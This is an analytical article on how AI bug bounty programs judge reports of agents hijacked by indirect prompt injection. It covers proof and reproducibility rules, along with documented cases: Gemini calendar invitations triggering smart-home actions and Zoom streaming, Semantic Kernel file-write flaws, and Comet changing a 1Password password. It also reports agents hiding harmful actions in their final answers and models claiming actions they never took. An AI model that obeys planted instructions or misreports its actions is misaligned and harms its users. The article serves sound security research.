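0din, Mozilla's bounty program for generative AI, pays for flaws in agents made by other companies. Its criteria for agents separate what an attack can read, write and execute. The write category, which includes modifying files and tampering with configuration, is the closest to a state-changing action. 0din does not pay for attacks that require an explicit instruction, such as persuading people to paste a prompt into their own agent. This excludes more than Microsoft's rule about attacker-only impact, because the person who pastes the prompt may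 be a victim.

| Program and date of wording | Name used | Attacker required? | Victim required? | Does a missing confirmation matter? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI program, October 2025 | Rogue actions | Yes | Yes | Not part of the definition | One panel for abuse and security |
| Chrome, December 2025 | Rogue actions | Yes | Yes, the browser's user | Yes, for actions | Chrome's reward program |
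| Microsoft Copilot, April 2026 | None; closest is "Inference Manipulation" | Yes, for prompt injection | Yes, someone other than the attacker | Not mentioned | Microsoft |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, February to March 2026 (closed) | None; closest is "Inference Manipulation" | Yes, for prompt injection | Yes, someone other than the attacker | Not mentioned | Microsoft |
| OpenAI, hijacked agents, March 2026 | Third-party prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Safety and Security bounty teams |
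| OpenAI, its own website, March 2026 | Disallowed action | Only under the general rules | No; OpenAI itself is affected | Not mentioned | Safety and Security bounty teams |
| OpenAI, other harm, March 2026 | Potentially harmful action | Only under the general rules | Not named, but harm must be material | Not mentioned | Safety and Security bounty teams |
| 0din, undated | None; "write" is one kind of impact | Yes | Yes | Attacks that need no interaction rate higher | 0din |

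Chrome is the only program in the table whose rules make a missing confirmation part of the definition of the bug. Reviewers at the other programs can still take it into account. A reviewer at Microsoft, for example, could treat a click on "Approve" as a user action that weakens the claim, or as proof that the product showed a misleading question. Researchers cannot tell from the published wording which view the reviewer will take.

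### Safety or security?

OpenAI lists hijacked agents under its Safety bounty. It sends researchers to its older Security program when an issue gives users access "beyond authorized permissions." That program had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

In the inbox example, the agent never exceeds its permissions, so a report belongs in the Safety program. If the same planted email got the agent to open another customer's mailbox, an access check would have failed and the report would belong in the Security program. OpenAI therefore divides the two programs roughly where the confused deputy problem begins.

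The main benefit is that researchers don't have to find a broken security control. A reviewer using a conventional checklist on the inbox example would find no failed check and might close the report, but OpenAI has told its reviewers and the public that such a finding can still count. The Safety program can also cover problems with no individual victim, such as disallowed actions on OpenAI's own website.

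The safety label may also give OpenAI more freedom in how it responds. As with an abuse risk under Google's rules, OpenAI can pay for a finding about the misuse of a feature without implying that it can eliminate the whole problem. OpenAI has not given this as its reason for the label, and it still requires a clear set of remedial steps, so researchers have to identify something the company can change.

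Researchers lose the most from the division between OpenAI's Security and Safety programs, because Safety pays less. SecurityWeek reported a maximum of $7,500 when the Safety program launched. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had increased its security bounties, with base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and Codex. Unless OpenAI has raised the Safety maximum as well, a report that moves from Security to Safety can lose most of its reward. That gives researchers a reason to present a hijacked agent as a failure of access control even when every access check worked.

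OpenAI's division also groups together problems with different victims. The Safety program covers people who evade account bans or get around controls on automation, where OpenAI is protecting itself from its users. It also covers cases where a stranger uses an email to take over a user's agent, and there the user needs protection even though the access checks worked.

OpenAI says its two bounty teams triage submissions and may reroute them "depending on scope and ownership," so a report won't fail just because someone filed it with the wrong program. However, the researcher may learn which rules and rewards apply only after submitting it.

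Google ended a comparable division in October 2025, when it had a single panel start paying the higher of the abuse and security rewards, SecurityWeek reported. Google requires a rogue action to have a security impact, but it doesn't treat hijacked agents purely as a security matter, because the researcher's pay no longer depends on whether the flaw is correctly labeled abuse or security. OpenAI could adopt the same payment rule and keep its two programs. This would preserve the main advantage of the Safety program, which is that it considers flaws that break no access check, and would remove much of the incentive to mislabel them.

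### Pressure on the programs in 2026

While these companies were widening their rules to cover agents, AI-generated reports were making bounty programs harder to run. Google writes in *Expanding Transparency* that it now sees 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023 and that the average report is three times as long. Some companies have responded by restricting what they accept or from whom. GitHub split its program into a public and a private one in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). By early October, Google had stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its bounty for open-source software (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

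Google's freeze could affect some agent findings, since developers often build agents from open-source components. A researcher who finds that a Google component passes a planted instruction straight to a tool may now have to show the effect in a finished Google product that another program covers. Google has also reduced some Chrome rewards, and SecurityWeek reported that researchers have complained that certain Chrome bugs now earn a tenth of what they did. Google gave the volume of AI-generated submissions as its reason for the freeze and for ending some Chrome bonuses, so neither change seems to reflect a new view of unauthorized actions.

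Google is also making more of its decisions public, which would help clarify vague wording such as "a clear security impact." The Chrome program already publishes all reported security vulnerabilities after a delay, so outsiders should eventually see how Google applies its rules on confirmations and mitigations. Google will also automatically publish reports submitted to the Google & Alphabet program from December 1, 2026, if they earn $10,000 or more and at least 30 days have passed since the fix. That policy does not mention the separate AI program, so it may not apply to rogue actions reported there.

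Google also exempts reports from special events that may involve unreleased products. At an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, the first that Google devoted to AI, researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Six months later, Kotsovinos and Flynn put Google's total rewards for AI-related issues at just over $430,000. If that total includes the Tokyo rewards, nearly all the money came from that one event, and the new policy would not require Google to publish the event's reports.

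## What must a report prove?

Together, the vendors' rules require a researcher to prove five things about a hijacked agent. An outsider's content must be able to reach the agent, and the victim must be someone other than the researcher. The agent must actually have changed something without the user's consent, and the change must cause material harm. OpenAI also requires the attack to work at least half the time, which can be hard to show because a model's behavior varies.

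### The route and the victim

Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo presented a poster, *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. They describe their program as covering "rogue actions impacting user security caused by indirect prompt injection." A researcher who reports the inbox example to Google therefore has to show that the instructions came from outside the victim's mailbox. The evidence would be the email, the unrelated account that sent it, and a record of the assistant opening it. The proof fails if the researcher pasted the instructions into the assistant or put them in a document that only the user could edit.

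The researcher also has to show that a stranger would know enough to write the email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest without this requirement, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in simulated tasks. Participants could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a real attacker would first have to find details such as the ID of the email to tamper with. A bounty report that relies on such an ID needs to explain how an attacker would get it. The inbox example doesn't have this problem, because "the latest letter from the user's bank" identifies the letter without an ID.

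Researchers prove that someone else can be a victim by attacking a second account of their own. ITPro reports that OpenAI requires any victim account to be a test account that the researcher owns, and forbids tests that put real accounts at risk. The attacker's and victim's accounts should share no access. If the attacker's account could already send mail from the victim's mailbox, the agent gave the attacker no new access.

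### Proof that the agent acted

A model can write "I have forwarded the letter" without calling the send-mail tool. Microsoft's AI bounty excludes a similar case, in which the model "pretends to run arbitrary code provided to it." A screenshot of the model's answer is therefore weak evidence that it took the action.

The agent's final answer is just as unreliable when it mentions nothing unusual. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action, its answer met the concealment criteria about half the time. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check the agent's tool calls against the target action, and scored the final answer separately.

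A log of tool calls is better evidence than the assistant's answer, but a tool call is only a request. Many of the tools in the contest returned simulated or prepared results, so a matching call counted as a success even though no real email went out. In a live product, the mail server might refuse the same call. The best evidence in the inbox example would be the bank's letter in the outside mailbox and a log showing that the assistant sent it. The log is needed to rule out the possibility that the researcher forwarded the letter by hand.

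Vendors can also check their own records. For its Microsoft 365 Copilot event in early 2026, Microsoft asked researchers to type a command that displays the conversation's ID, submit the ID through the thumbs-down button, and include it in the report. This presumably lets staff look up the conversation in Microsoft's records, which a researcher can't have edited.

### Consent and harm

To prove that the user didn't consent, a researcher needs the log, the user's exact request, the agent's stored memory and standing instructions, its approval settings, and every dialog the product displayed. A user who told the assistant last week to forward all bank letters to an accountant has arguably approved today's forwarding, even though today's request was only for a summary. A new test account makes the proof easier because it has no such history. Microsoft asked researchers at the event for "details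 of how you would expect the system to behave," which meant stating what the user had authorized. If the product displayed a confirmation prompt and the user clicked "Approve," the researcher has to show why the click was not real consent.

Whether a change is harmful depends on the situation, and even marking a message as read can be serious. In one of the contest's scenarios, a user asked the assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user could then miss the deadline and lose money. A researcher who finds a flaw of this kind should demonstrate it on a message that matters.

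However, the researcher usually can't let the harm happen. Microsoft's testing rules for online services prohibit exploiting a flaw "beyond initial proof of concept" and require anyone who accidentally reaches other people's data to stop immediately. So the researcher demonstrates the change in an experiment and then argues that it would lead to the harm. In *Verify the output of the tools*, a general guide for its researchers, Google asks for a verified bug and a "viable attack scenario," and warns that a report without a realistic security impact will probably earn nothing.

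### "Once every hundred times"

Even with all this evidence, the vendor's staff may be unable to reproduce the attack. Google found in the first year of its AI rewards that a well-written report with a clear video was sometimes not enough. A model's responses are partly random, and closely related models can respond differently to the same request. Google also changes how it tunes its models, so a problem can disappear and later come back. When nothing happened, Google's staff couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the effect occurred "about once every hundred times" and they had to keep trying.

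Suppose an attack succeeds independently in each trial with probability $p$. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ trials is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a 1 percent attack, ten trials reveal nothing about 90 percent of the time, and a hundred trials still reveal nothing 37 percent of the time. To see the effect at least once with 95 percent confidence, staff need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

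which means 299 trials. If all 299 fail, staff can reasonably doubt that the rate is as high as 1 percent, but they still haven't shown that the researcher made it up. Google (2025) later counted over 150 AI reports in that first year. Giving each of 150 reports 299 trials would have taken almost 45,000 runs, and many of those would have required someone to restore the test account afterwards.

The calculation also assumes that staff are testing under the right conditions. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested how the timing of planted text affected GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. The attack succeeded in 60 percent of runs when the text was at the agent's first step and in none when it was at the fifth. The test used only 20 runs per condition, and the exact rates may not hold for newer agents. More usefully, the paper separates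 runs in which the model read the instructions and ignored them from runs in which the agent stopped before reaching them.

If a planted email is at the top of the researcher's test mailbox but far down in the reviewer's, the assistant may never open it in the reviewer's tests. The reviewer could run the test 299 times and learn only that the assistant doesn't read that far. A good report therefore specifies where the planted text was and what else was in the mailbox. The reviewer should then check the log to see whether the agent read the text before counting a run as a failure to reproduce the result.

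### OpenAI's 50 percent rule

OpenAI avoids most of these long searches by requiring that a hijack be "reproducible at least 50% of the time." Its announcement doesn't specify how many trials to run, who runs them, or whether a run counts if the agent never reads the planted text, though these details can decide whether a report qualifies.

Suppose OpenAI's staff run ten trials and accept the report if at least five succeed. They would wrongly reject an attack with a true success rate of 60 percent about 17 percent of the time, and wrongly accept one with a true rate of 30 percent about 15 percent of the time. With a hundred trials and the same 50 percent cutoff, they would accept the first attack about 98 percent of the time and the second almost never.

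Staff could instead demand strong statistical evidence that the true rate is above 50 percent. In ten trials, that would take nine successes, because an attack that works exactly half the time succeeds eight or more times in about 5.5 percent of batches, just over the usual 5 percent threshold. But an attack that works 60 percent of the time reaches nine successes in only about one batch in twenty, so staff would reject nearly every report of such an attack even though it meets the rule. It seems more sensible to treat 50 percent as a cutoff for the observed rate and to run more trials when the result is close.

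A researcher's own count can also be misleading. If an attack works 30 percent of the time and the researcher runs five batches of ten attempts, there is a 56 percent chance that at least one batch meets the cutoff. A report that includes only that batch makes the attack look more reliable than it is. OpenAI could prevent this by asking for the total number of attempts, including failures, or by fixing the number of trials in advance.

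### Why a vendor would want a threshold

The simplest reason is that triage takes time. If an attack works half the time, five failures in a row happen only about 3 percent of the time, so a reviewer who sees five can reasonably ask for more evidence and move on. Bounty programs need such shortcuts because invalid reports also take time to disprove. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reported in November 2026 that the bounty for Meta's Muse agent had received more than 630 submissions, of which 64 were valid. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, which is guidance for Chrome's security staff, describes reports written partly or wholly by AI as "often nonsense" and says the important facts are hard to find even in the others.

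Report volume alone is a weaker argument than it was, because bounty platforms are automating part of the work. Ng (2026) reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that HackerOne received 22 percent more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and now has AI agents close obvious spam and duplicates. HackenProof, which specializes in cryptocurrency, said AI was handling 70 percent of its submissions without human help. An AI reviewer could also repeat a planted-email test hundreds of times if the vendor has a test environment that resets itself.

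A reliable attack also makes it easier to tell whether a fix works. If an attack succeeded half the time before the fix, the chance of it failing ten times in a row would be about one in a thousand if the fix did nothing. An attack that succeeds 1 percent of the time will usually fail ten times in a row even without a fix. After one prompt injection report, Meta said that its classifiers now detected the original attack and 100 variations of it. eWEEK noted that no outsider had validated the result and that Meta hadn't given a false-positive rate, the rate at which the classifiers block harmless pages.

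Duplicates are harder to handle because one trick can produce thousands of different texts. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. They found 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks, but the researchers concluded that many were the same few tricks reworded, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. People also reuse tricks. In the contest, 63 nearly identical texts, all telling the model it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

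Since Google pays only the first reporter, it has to decide whether two of these texts exploit the same flaw. When both attacks are reliable, engineers can block the first and see whether the second still works, but if each works only 1 percent of the time, they would need hundreds of trials to learn anything. The threshold doesn't reduce the number of duplicates by itself, because if one wording works 70 percent of the time, a slightly different wording probably meets it too.

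### What happens when attackers try again

The main argument against a threshold is that an attacker doesn't need a reliable attack. If an attacker sends a malicious email to 10,000 people whose assistants all read it, and the attack works 1 percent of the time, it succeeds about 100 times. An email that works half the time but reaches only 100 people succeeds about 50 times. OpenAI's rule would exclude the first attack and could accept the second.

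The attacker doesn't have to send anything in bulk. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for its Claude Opus 5 model, a report on the model's testing, notes that one text planted in a public web page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reported that an earlier 1 percent attack success rate in Anthropic's own tests represented "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem."

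Attackers can also make repeated attempts on one target. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 measured how much this helps:

| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Success within several attempts | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark, 2025 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, February 2026 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |
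| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark, July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, which are for the model without additional safeguards. Gray Swan, a security firm, also ran the contest described above. Anthropic published the July figures, so the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a competitor. The last column applies the formula above to the one-attempt rate. The tests used different tasks and attacks, so only the last two rows can be compared with each other.

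Trying again helped in every test, but less than it would have if all attempts had the same independent chance of success, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic tested Opus 5, with extended thinking and no additional safeguards, in 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen, with 200 attack attempts in each. Attacks succeeded 0.54 percent of the time overall, but every success came from a single scenario, where the rate was about 7.5 percent. An agent with a low average rate can therefore still be fairly easy to hijack in one task, which is the task a bounty researcher would report.

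Successes were more spread out in Anthropic's coding test, which also began without additional safeguards. Only 0.56 percent of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic's additional safeguard reduced these figures to 0.18 percent and 4 of 40.

An attacker who tries again can also learn from the failures. *IterInject* (2026) tested a program that rewrites a planted instruction after seeing how the agent responded. The program succeeded in 635 of 992 simulated cases across four models, and 616 of those successes went beyond what the first version achieved. On average, the first success came at about the third version. Attacks that caused direct harm generally took more rewriting than attacks that stole data. If this is also true of real products, a reliability threshold may exclude more early reports of unauthorized actions than of data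 leaks.

These experiments give attackers advantages they would often lack in practice. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target's setup, and that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. An attacker who sends a stranger twenty emails may not know whether the assistant read any of them. But an attacker with an account on the same product can test hundreds of versions there, unseen by the victim, and send only the one that works best.

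This also makes the 50 percent rule less restrictive than it appears. In the contest, only 0.5 percent of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. That figure covers all the texts people tried, most of which never worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attacks, at least half of those against the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model. So a researcher may have to try hundreds of texts to find one that works, but that text may meet OpenAI's threshold or come close. If it works only 20 percent of the time, the researcher can keep rewriting it, as an attacker would.

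The rule does exclude attacks that stay unreliable after all this work, even if they could harm many people. Microsoft is more flexible: it considers ease of exploitation when it triages a report, but its severity classification sets no minimum success rate. A reviewer can therefore take a rare but disastrous action seriously, though researchers can't tell in advance what success rate would be too low.

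Better records would reduce the need for a threshold. Google's staff had to reproduce the behavior because a video didn't show them enough, and Google said it would look for ways to collect the necessary metadata without compromising users' privacy. If a vendor can look up the conversation and confirm that the assistant read a stranger's email and forwarded the bank's letter, a single success proves that the attack is possible. The vendor still needs repeated trials to estimate how often the attack works and to test a fix, but it can automate them, as Anthropic did when it ran 200 attempts per scenario. OpenAI could keep the 50 percent rule for reports it can't confirm from its own records, and accept a lower rate when it can and the researcher has disclosed every attempt.

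## Which unauthorized actions have been reported, and how did vendors judge them?

Researchers have found ways to make AI agents delete calendar entries, open windows, write files to a computer and change a password without the user's request. Google, Microsoft and Perplexity each changed their software in response. Public accounts rarely include the amount a vendor paid for a report or its assessment of the flaw's severity, so the vendor's fixes are often the best evidence of how serious it considered the flaw.

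### Calendars, homes and phones

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They needed only the victim's email address. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation or the subject of an email, then waited for the user to ask Gemini an ordinary question such as "what are my next events?" Gemini read the planted title along with the rest of the calendar. The researchers ran all the experiments on their own accounts.

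In one attack, Gemini deleted a random event using the calendar tools it had just used to answer the question. Other attacks reached tools unrelated to the question, although Google had tried to prevent this. Gemini has several specialized agents, which only its coordinating model may start. But the calendar agent passed its output, including the invitation's title, to the coordinator. When the user later thanked Gemini, the coordinator called the Google Home agent, which opened the windows, started the boiler or turned on the lights.

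Gemini used the access the user had given it to their calendar and home. On Android phones it could also launch other apps, and the attacks used those apps' permissions. In one case Gemini opened Zoom and streamed the user's video to the attacker's meeting. A user who had checked only Gemini's own permissions might not have expected this, because it was Zoom that had permission to use the camera.

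*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) classifies the Zoom attack as spyware because of its final result. It notes that the invitation takes effect only when the user asks about the calendar, and even then not every time.

Nassi and colleagues rated 14 possible outcomes using a method adapted from a security standard for cars. They scored likelihood as the average of six factors, each from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks got full marks for ordinary equipment, unlimited opportunity and short preparation, and 2 for each of the other factors (expertise, knowledge of the victim and user interaction):

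$$\frac{3+3+3+2+2+2}{6}=2.5$$

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely." For impact, they used the worst of four scores, for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. The table gives their ratings. Its second column, which is not theirs, separates changes from disclosures and from text alone.

| Outcome | Kind | Risk | Estimated risk with defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Action | Critical | Medium |
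| Streaming the user's video | Action and disclosure | Critical | Medium |
| Leaking emails | Disclosure | Critical | Medium |
| A worm that leaks data and spreads by email | Disclosure | Critical | Medium |
| Leaking meetings | Disclosure | Very high | Medium |
| Phishing | Text | Very high | Medium |
| Starting the boiler | Action | High | Low |
| Switching the lights | Action | High | Low |
| Locating the user | Disclosure | High | Low |
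| Offensive language | Text | High | Low |
| Deleting or adding calendar events | Action | Medium | Very low |
| Downloading a file to the phone | Action | Medium | Very low |
| Spam | Text | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation through altered memory | Action and text | Low | Very low |

The paper's headline figure is that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its own list gives 10 of 14, or 71 percent. The researchers delivered the Zoom attack both by invitation and by email, and counting it twice would give 11 of 15, or 73 percent.

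Some of the 14 outcomes do not rest on new experiments. The disinformation case relies on an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger, and the paper presents phishing and the worm as extensions of other attacks. The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is to attempt, and none of its six factors records how often Gemini obeyed. Small changes in scoring would not change the main conclusion. If the attacks needed a less common request from the user, the average likelihood score would fall to 2.33, or "likely," but every outcome now rated high or above would remain at least high.

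All four critical ratings come from the privacy score. Opening the windows is rated critical because someone could photograph the resident through them. The danger of a burglar climbing in would only have made the rating very high. Deleting a meeting is rated medium because the user can easily restore it. An action that neither exposes anything private nor endangers anyone is therefore unlikely to be rated critical, even if it is plainly unauthorized.

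The researchers reported their findings through Google's bug bounty on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defenses. In a statement written for the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical," which is an odd word for attacks the researchers had recorded on video. But it also described "a focused, high-priority effort" in response. Google says it:

- required confirmation for more operations, including device control and actions across applications
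- improved its detection of suspicious links
- deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions

Google tested these defenses internally by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. The last column of the table is a separate estimate by Nassi and colleagues. It assumes that an attacker facing the defenses they proposed would need deep expertise, a cluster of specialized processors and months of preparation, so it does not measure how well Google's own changes worked.

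The paper doesn't mention a payment or a CVE number, the standard identifier for a cataloged software flaw. Google clearly accepted the report, though, and this kind of smart-home attack closely resembles heise's later example of a qualifying rogue action. Deleting a random meeting would be a weaker claim under the October 2025 rules because its security impact is less clear.

Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* described indirect prompt injections as "exceedingly rare" but hard to defend against. It quoted Andy Wen, a security product director at Google Workspace, on the problem: "It's going to be with us for a while."

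### Messages

Attacks often arrive through email and calendar invitations, but there is much less public evidence of agents sending messages in a victim's name. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated an agent doing this in 2023 with a mock application. The Gemini study describes a worm that attackers could build to send its instructions to the victim's contacts, but it does not show Gemini sending the emails.

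EchoLeak is the best-known email attack on a real product. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of public reports about agents, describes how a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data when the user asked it for something else, even if the user never clicked on the email. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) counts EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) among the exploits that vendors have confirmed. EchoLeak is not an unauthorized action in the strict sense, because Copilot disclosed information but did not send an email, delete a file or change a setting.

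The inbox example, in which an assistant sends a resignation to the user's employer, is therefore closer to a laboratory result than to any of these confirmed product flaws. That doesn't mean it is harder to carry out, since an attacker who can make an assistant search a mailbox and leak what it finds may need only one more tool to make it send mail. Vendors may have protected that tool earlier, however, because an email sent to the wrong person is an obvious risk even without an attacker.

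### Files and code

In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source toolkit for building agents. One of them, CVE-2026-25592, let a model write files to places it was not supposed to reach. Unlike Gemini's control of the windows, this access was unintended.

Semantic Kernel has a plugin that runs an agent's Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud. The agent runs on another computer, the host, which code in the sandbox cannot access. Helper functions on the host move files between the two. In the .NET version of the toolkit, a mistaken label made the download helper available to the model as a tool. The model could then choose where on the host to save a file, and the helper accepted any location. An attacker who planted instructions in something the agent read could use this to get a file out of the sandbox and eventually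 take over the host.

The agent's authority in this case came from the program running it, which would often belong to a developer or company. The person chatting with the agent might have had no right to write files on that machine. This flaw therefore resembles Hardy's compiler more closely than the inbox example does, because the agent could hold a privilege that the person instructing it lacked.

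Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 1.71.0 by removing the label, so the model can no longer call the helper. Developers can still call it from their own code, and Microsoft added a check that the destination is in a permitted folder. NIST's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* also gives a workaround in which developers add their own filter on function calls. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592*, the flaw became public on February 6, 2026, with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. Microsoft published its longer explanation three months later, presenting the flaw as its own discovery and mentioning no bounty.

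A related flaw let files move in the opposite direction, from the host into the sandbox. The upload helper accepted any file on the host, so planted instructions could make the agent copy over passwords or keys. By itself, this is an information disclosure flaw. Microsoft added protections for uploads too, but developers have to turn them on.

The other flaw, CVE-2026-26030, shows that a tool that seems only to read data can also cause an unauthorized action. Microsoft's researchers built an agent that searched a list of hotels. When the model supplied a city name, the toolkit inserted it into a line of code and ran the line. The researchers got past a safety check for forbidden terms and made the agent's computer open the calculator, a standard harmless way to prove that an attacker can run programs. In version 1.39.4 of the Python toolkit, Microsoft replaced the check with one that permits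 only a short list of safe operations.

A reviewer who looked only at the tool's name would have seen a hotel search. A rule that sorts tools into those that read and those that write, including one that asks for confirmation only before a write, works only if each tool does nothing beyond what its description promises.

Microsoft argues that the model behaved as designed in both cases and that the fault lay in the software that trusted its output. It advises developers that "any tool parameter the model can influence must be treated as attacker-controlled input." The same advice would apply to the three toolkits Mellafe Zuvic examined.

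Microsoft's diagnosis fits Semantic Kernel better than it fits Gemini. Removing the download helper from the model's tools took no intended feature away from users, because the model was never supposed to have it. Google couldn't remove Gemini's ability to open windows, since some users want it, so it had to make the feature harder to misuse, which is a less certain fix.

A CVE number is a poor guide to this difference. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini are both online services, but EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, has a number, while the paper on the Gemini attacks gives none. A number shows that someone cataloged the flaw, and a vendor may consider a flaw serious even if it has none.

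The Semantic Kernel case also shows that the person who builds an insecure agent is not always responsible for the flaw. In its Microsoft 365 Copilot event, Microsoft refused to pay for flaws in agents that users had designed badly. But someone who built an agent on the .NET toolkit could have used the sandbox exactly as intended and still exposed the host, so it would have made no sense to blame the builder. Microsoft accepted that the toolkit needed fixing.

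### Purchases and web forms

An AI browser can fill in forms and buy things because it works inside the user's open sessions on websites. Several tests in 2025 and 2026 targeted Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Perplexity confirmed some of the reported flaws, while the evidence for others comes from demonstrations by security firms.

The most serious confirmed case began with a calendar invitation. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* explains that instructions planted in the invitation could make Comet open the user's vault in the password manager 1Password, reveal the stored secrets and send them to an attacker. Comet could also take over the whole account by changing its password and collecting the details needed to recover it. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* adds that the user had to be signed in to 1Password already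 and would see only harmless-looking output during the attack.

Changing the password is an unauthorized action, and stealing the stored secrets is a disclosure. The password change may do more lasting damage, because someone who learns that a password has leaked can replace it, but the owner of a hijacked vault may be locked out.

Zenity Labs calls this a zero-click attack, meaning that it works without the victim doing anything, though CyberScoop reports that the user has to accept the invitation. Nassi and colleagues called their attack on Gemini "1/2-click" because it needed the user to check a calendar or inbox, which people do several times a day. Microsoft excludes attacks "requiring extensive or unlikely user actions," which is a more useful test here than counting clicks. Accepting an invitation and then asking about it is neither extensive nor unlikely.

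Zenity reported the Comet flaws in 2025, and CyberScoop dates the fix to February 2026. A related flaw let Comet read files on the user's computer. According to VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*, Zenity reported it on October 22, 2025, found a way around the first fix on January 27, 2026, and confirmed on February 13 that a second patch had stopped the attack. Comet's fix for local files blocked a type of address outright, so it did not rely on the model recognizing a malicious instruction.

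Perplexity had confirmed an earlier flaw in August 2025. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, reported that planted instructions could misdirect Comet's control of the browser. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing an agent, so they had a commercial reason to publicize the problem, but Perplexity did not dispute it. According to PPC Land, Perplexity's head of communications said that "this vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave. The head of communications also praised Perplexity's "pretty robust bounty program" but did not say whether Brave was paid.

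Two months later, Brave found that instructions could also reach Comet through screenshots. Sahib concluded in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that the weakness affected the whole industry and was not the result of one company's bad practices. He also wrote that OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser.

The clearest example of an unauthorized purchase comes from a test by the security firm Guardio. CyberMaterial reports that Guardio built a fake Walmart website and directed Comet to it. Comet filled in the saved card and address and completed the purchase without checking whether the shop was real. Particle News adds that Comet did not ask for confirmation. This demonstration shouldn't count as a vendor-confirmed flaw, unlike the 1Password attack.

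The fake shop case is also harder to classify because the attack did not require a secret command to Comet, only a site that looked like Walmart. If the user had asked for the product, they had approved a purchase, but not from a criminal. The mistake resembles the email to the wrong Mike, except that an attacker set it up.

Existing bounty rules poorly cover agents that are fooled by fake shops. Google's employees describe their AI program as covering rogue actions caused by indirect prompt injection, but a convincing fake shop may contain no planted instruction. OpenAI's clause on other harmful actions might fit better, because an attacker could abuse the behavior and a stolen payment is a material harm. OpenAI would still want a flaw it could fix in clear steps, such as a missing confirmation before payment. A report that the agent should be better at spotting fake shops sounds more like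 a request for a general improvement.

Another Guardio test falls partly outside the category. Guardio's researchers sent a fake Wells Fargo bank email, and Comet opened the link and guided the user toward entering login details on a fraudulent page. The agent helped with the deception, but the user would give away the password. Guardio also hid instructions in fake CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to exclude automated visitors, to make agents press invisible buttons and start downloads. Those downloads are unauthorized actions in the ordinary sense, because the agent itself started them on the attacker's instructions.

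### Reports that vendors turned away

Rejected reports are harder to study than those that led to fixes because vendors have little reason to announce a rejection. Most accounts therefore come from the researchers whose reports were rejected. Google's new publication policy won't change this much, since it covers only reports that earned a reward.

One of the earliest reports was Rehberger's 2023 finding that a web page could make ChatGPT leak the user's chat history through an image. OpenAI rejected it on the grounds that displaying images was a feature. That was true of image display alone, but the leak came from combining that feature with the user's private data and text written by a stranger.

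Rehberger responded by publishing the leak attack and looking for worse ones, which led him to the plugin attack on private code repositories. He had the better argument, because calling something a feature explains why a vendor wants to keep it but doesn't show that it is safe when a stranger can control it. OpenAI's rules now cover both kinds of attack.

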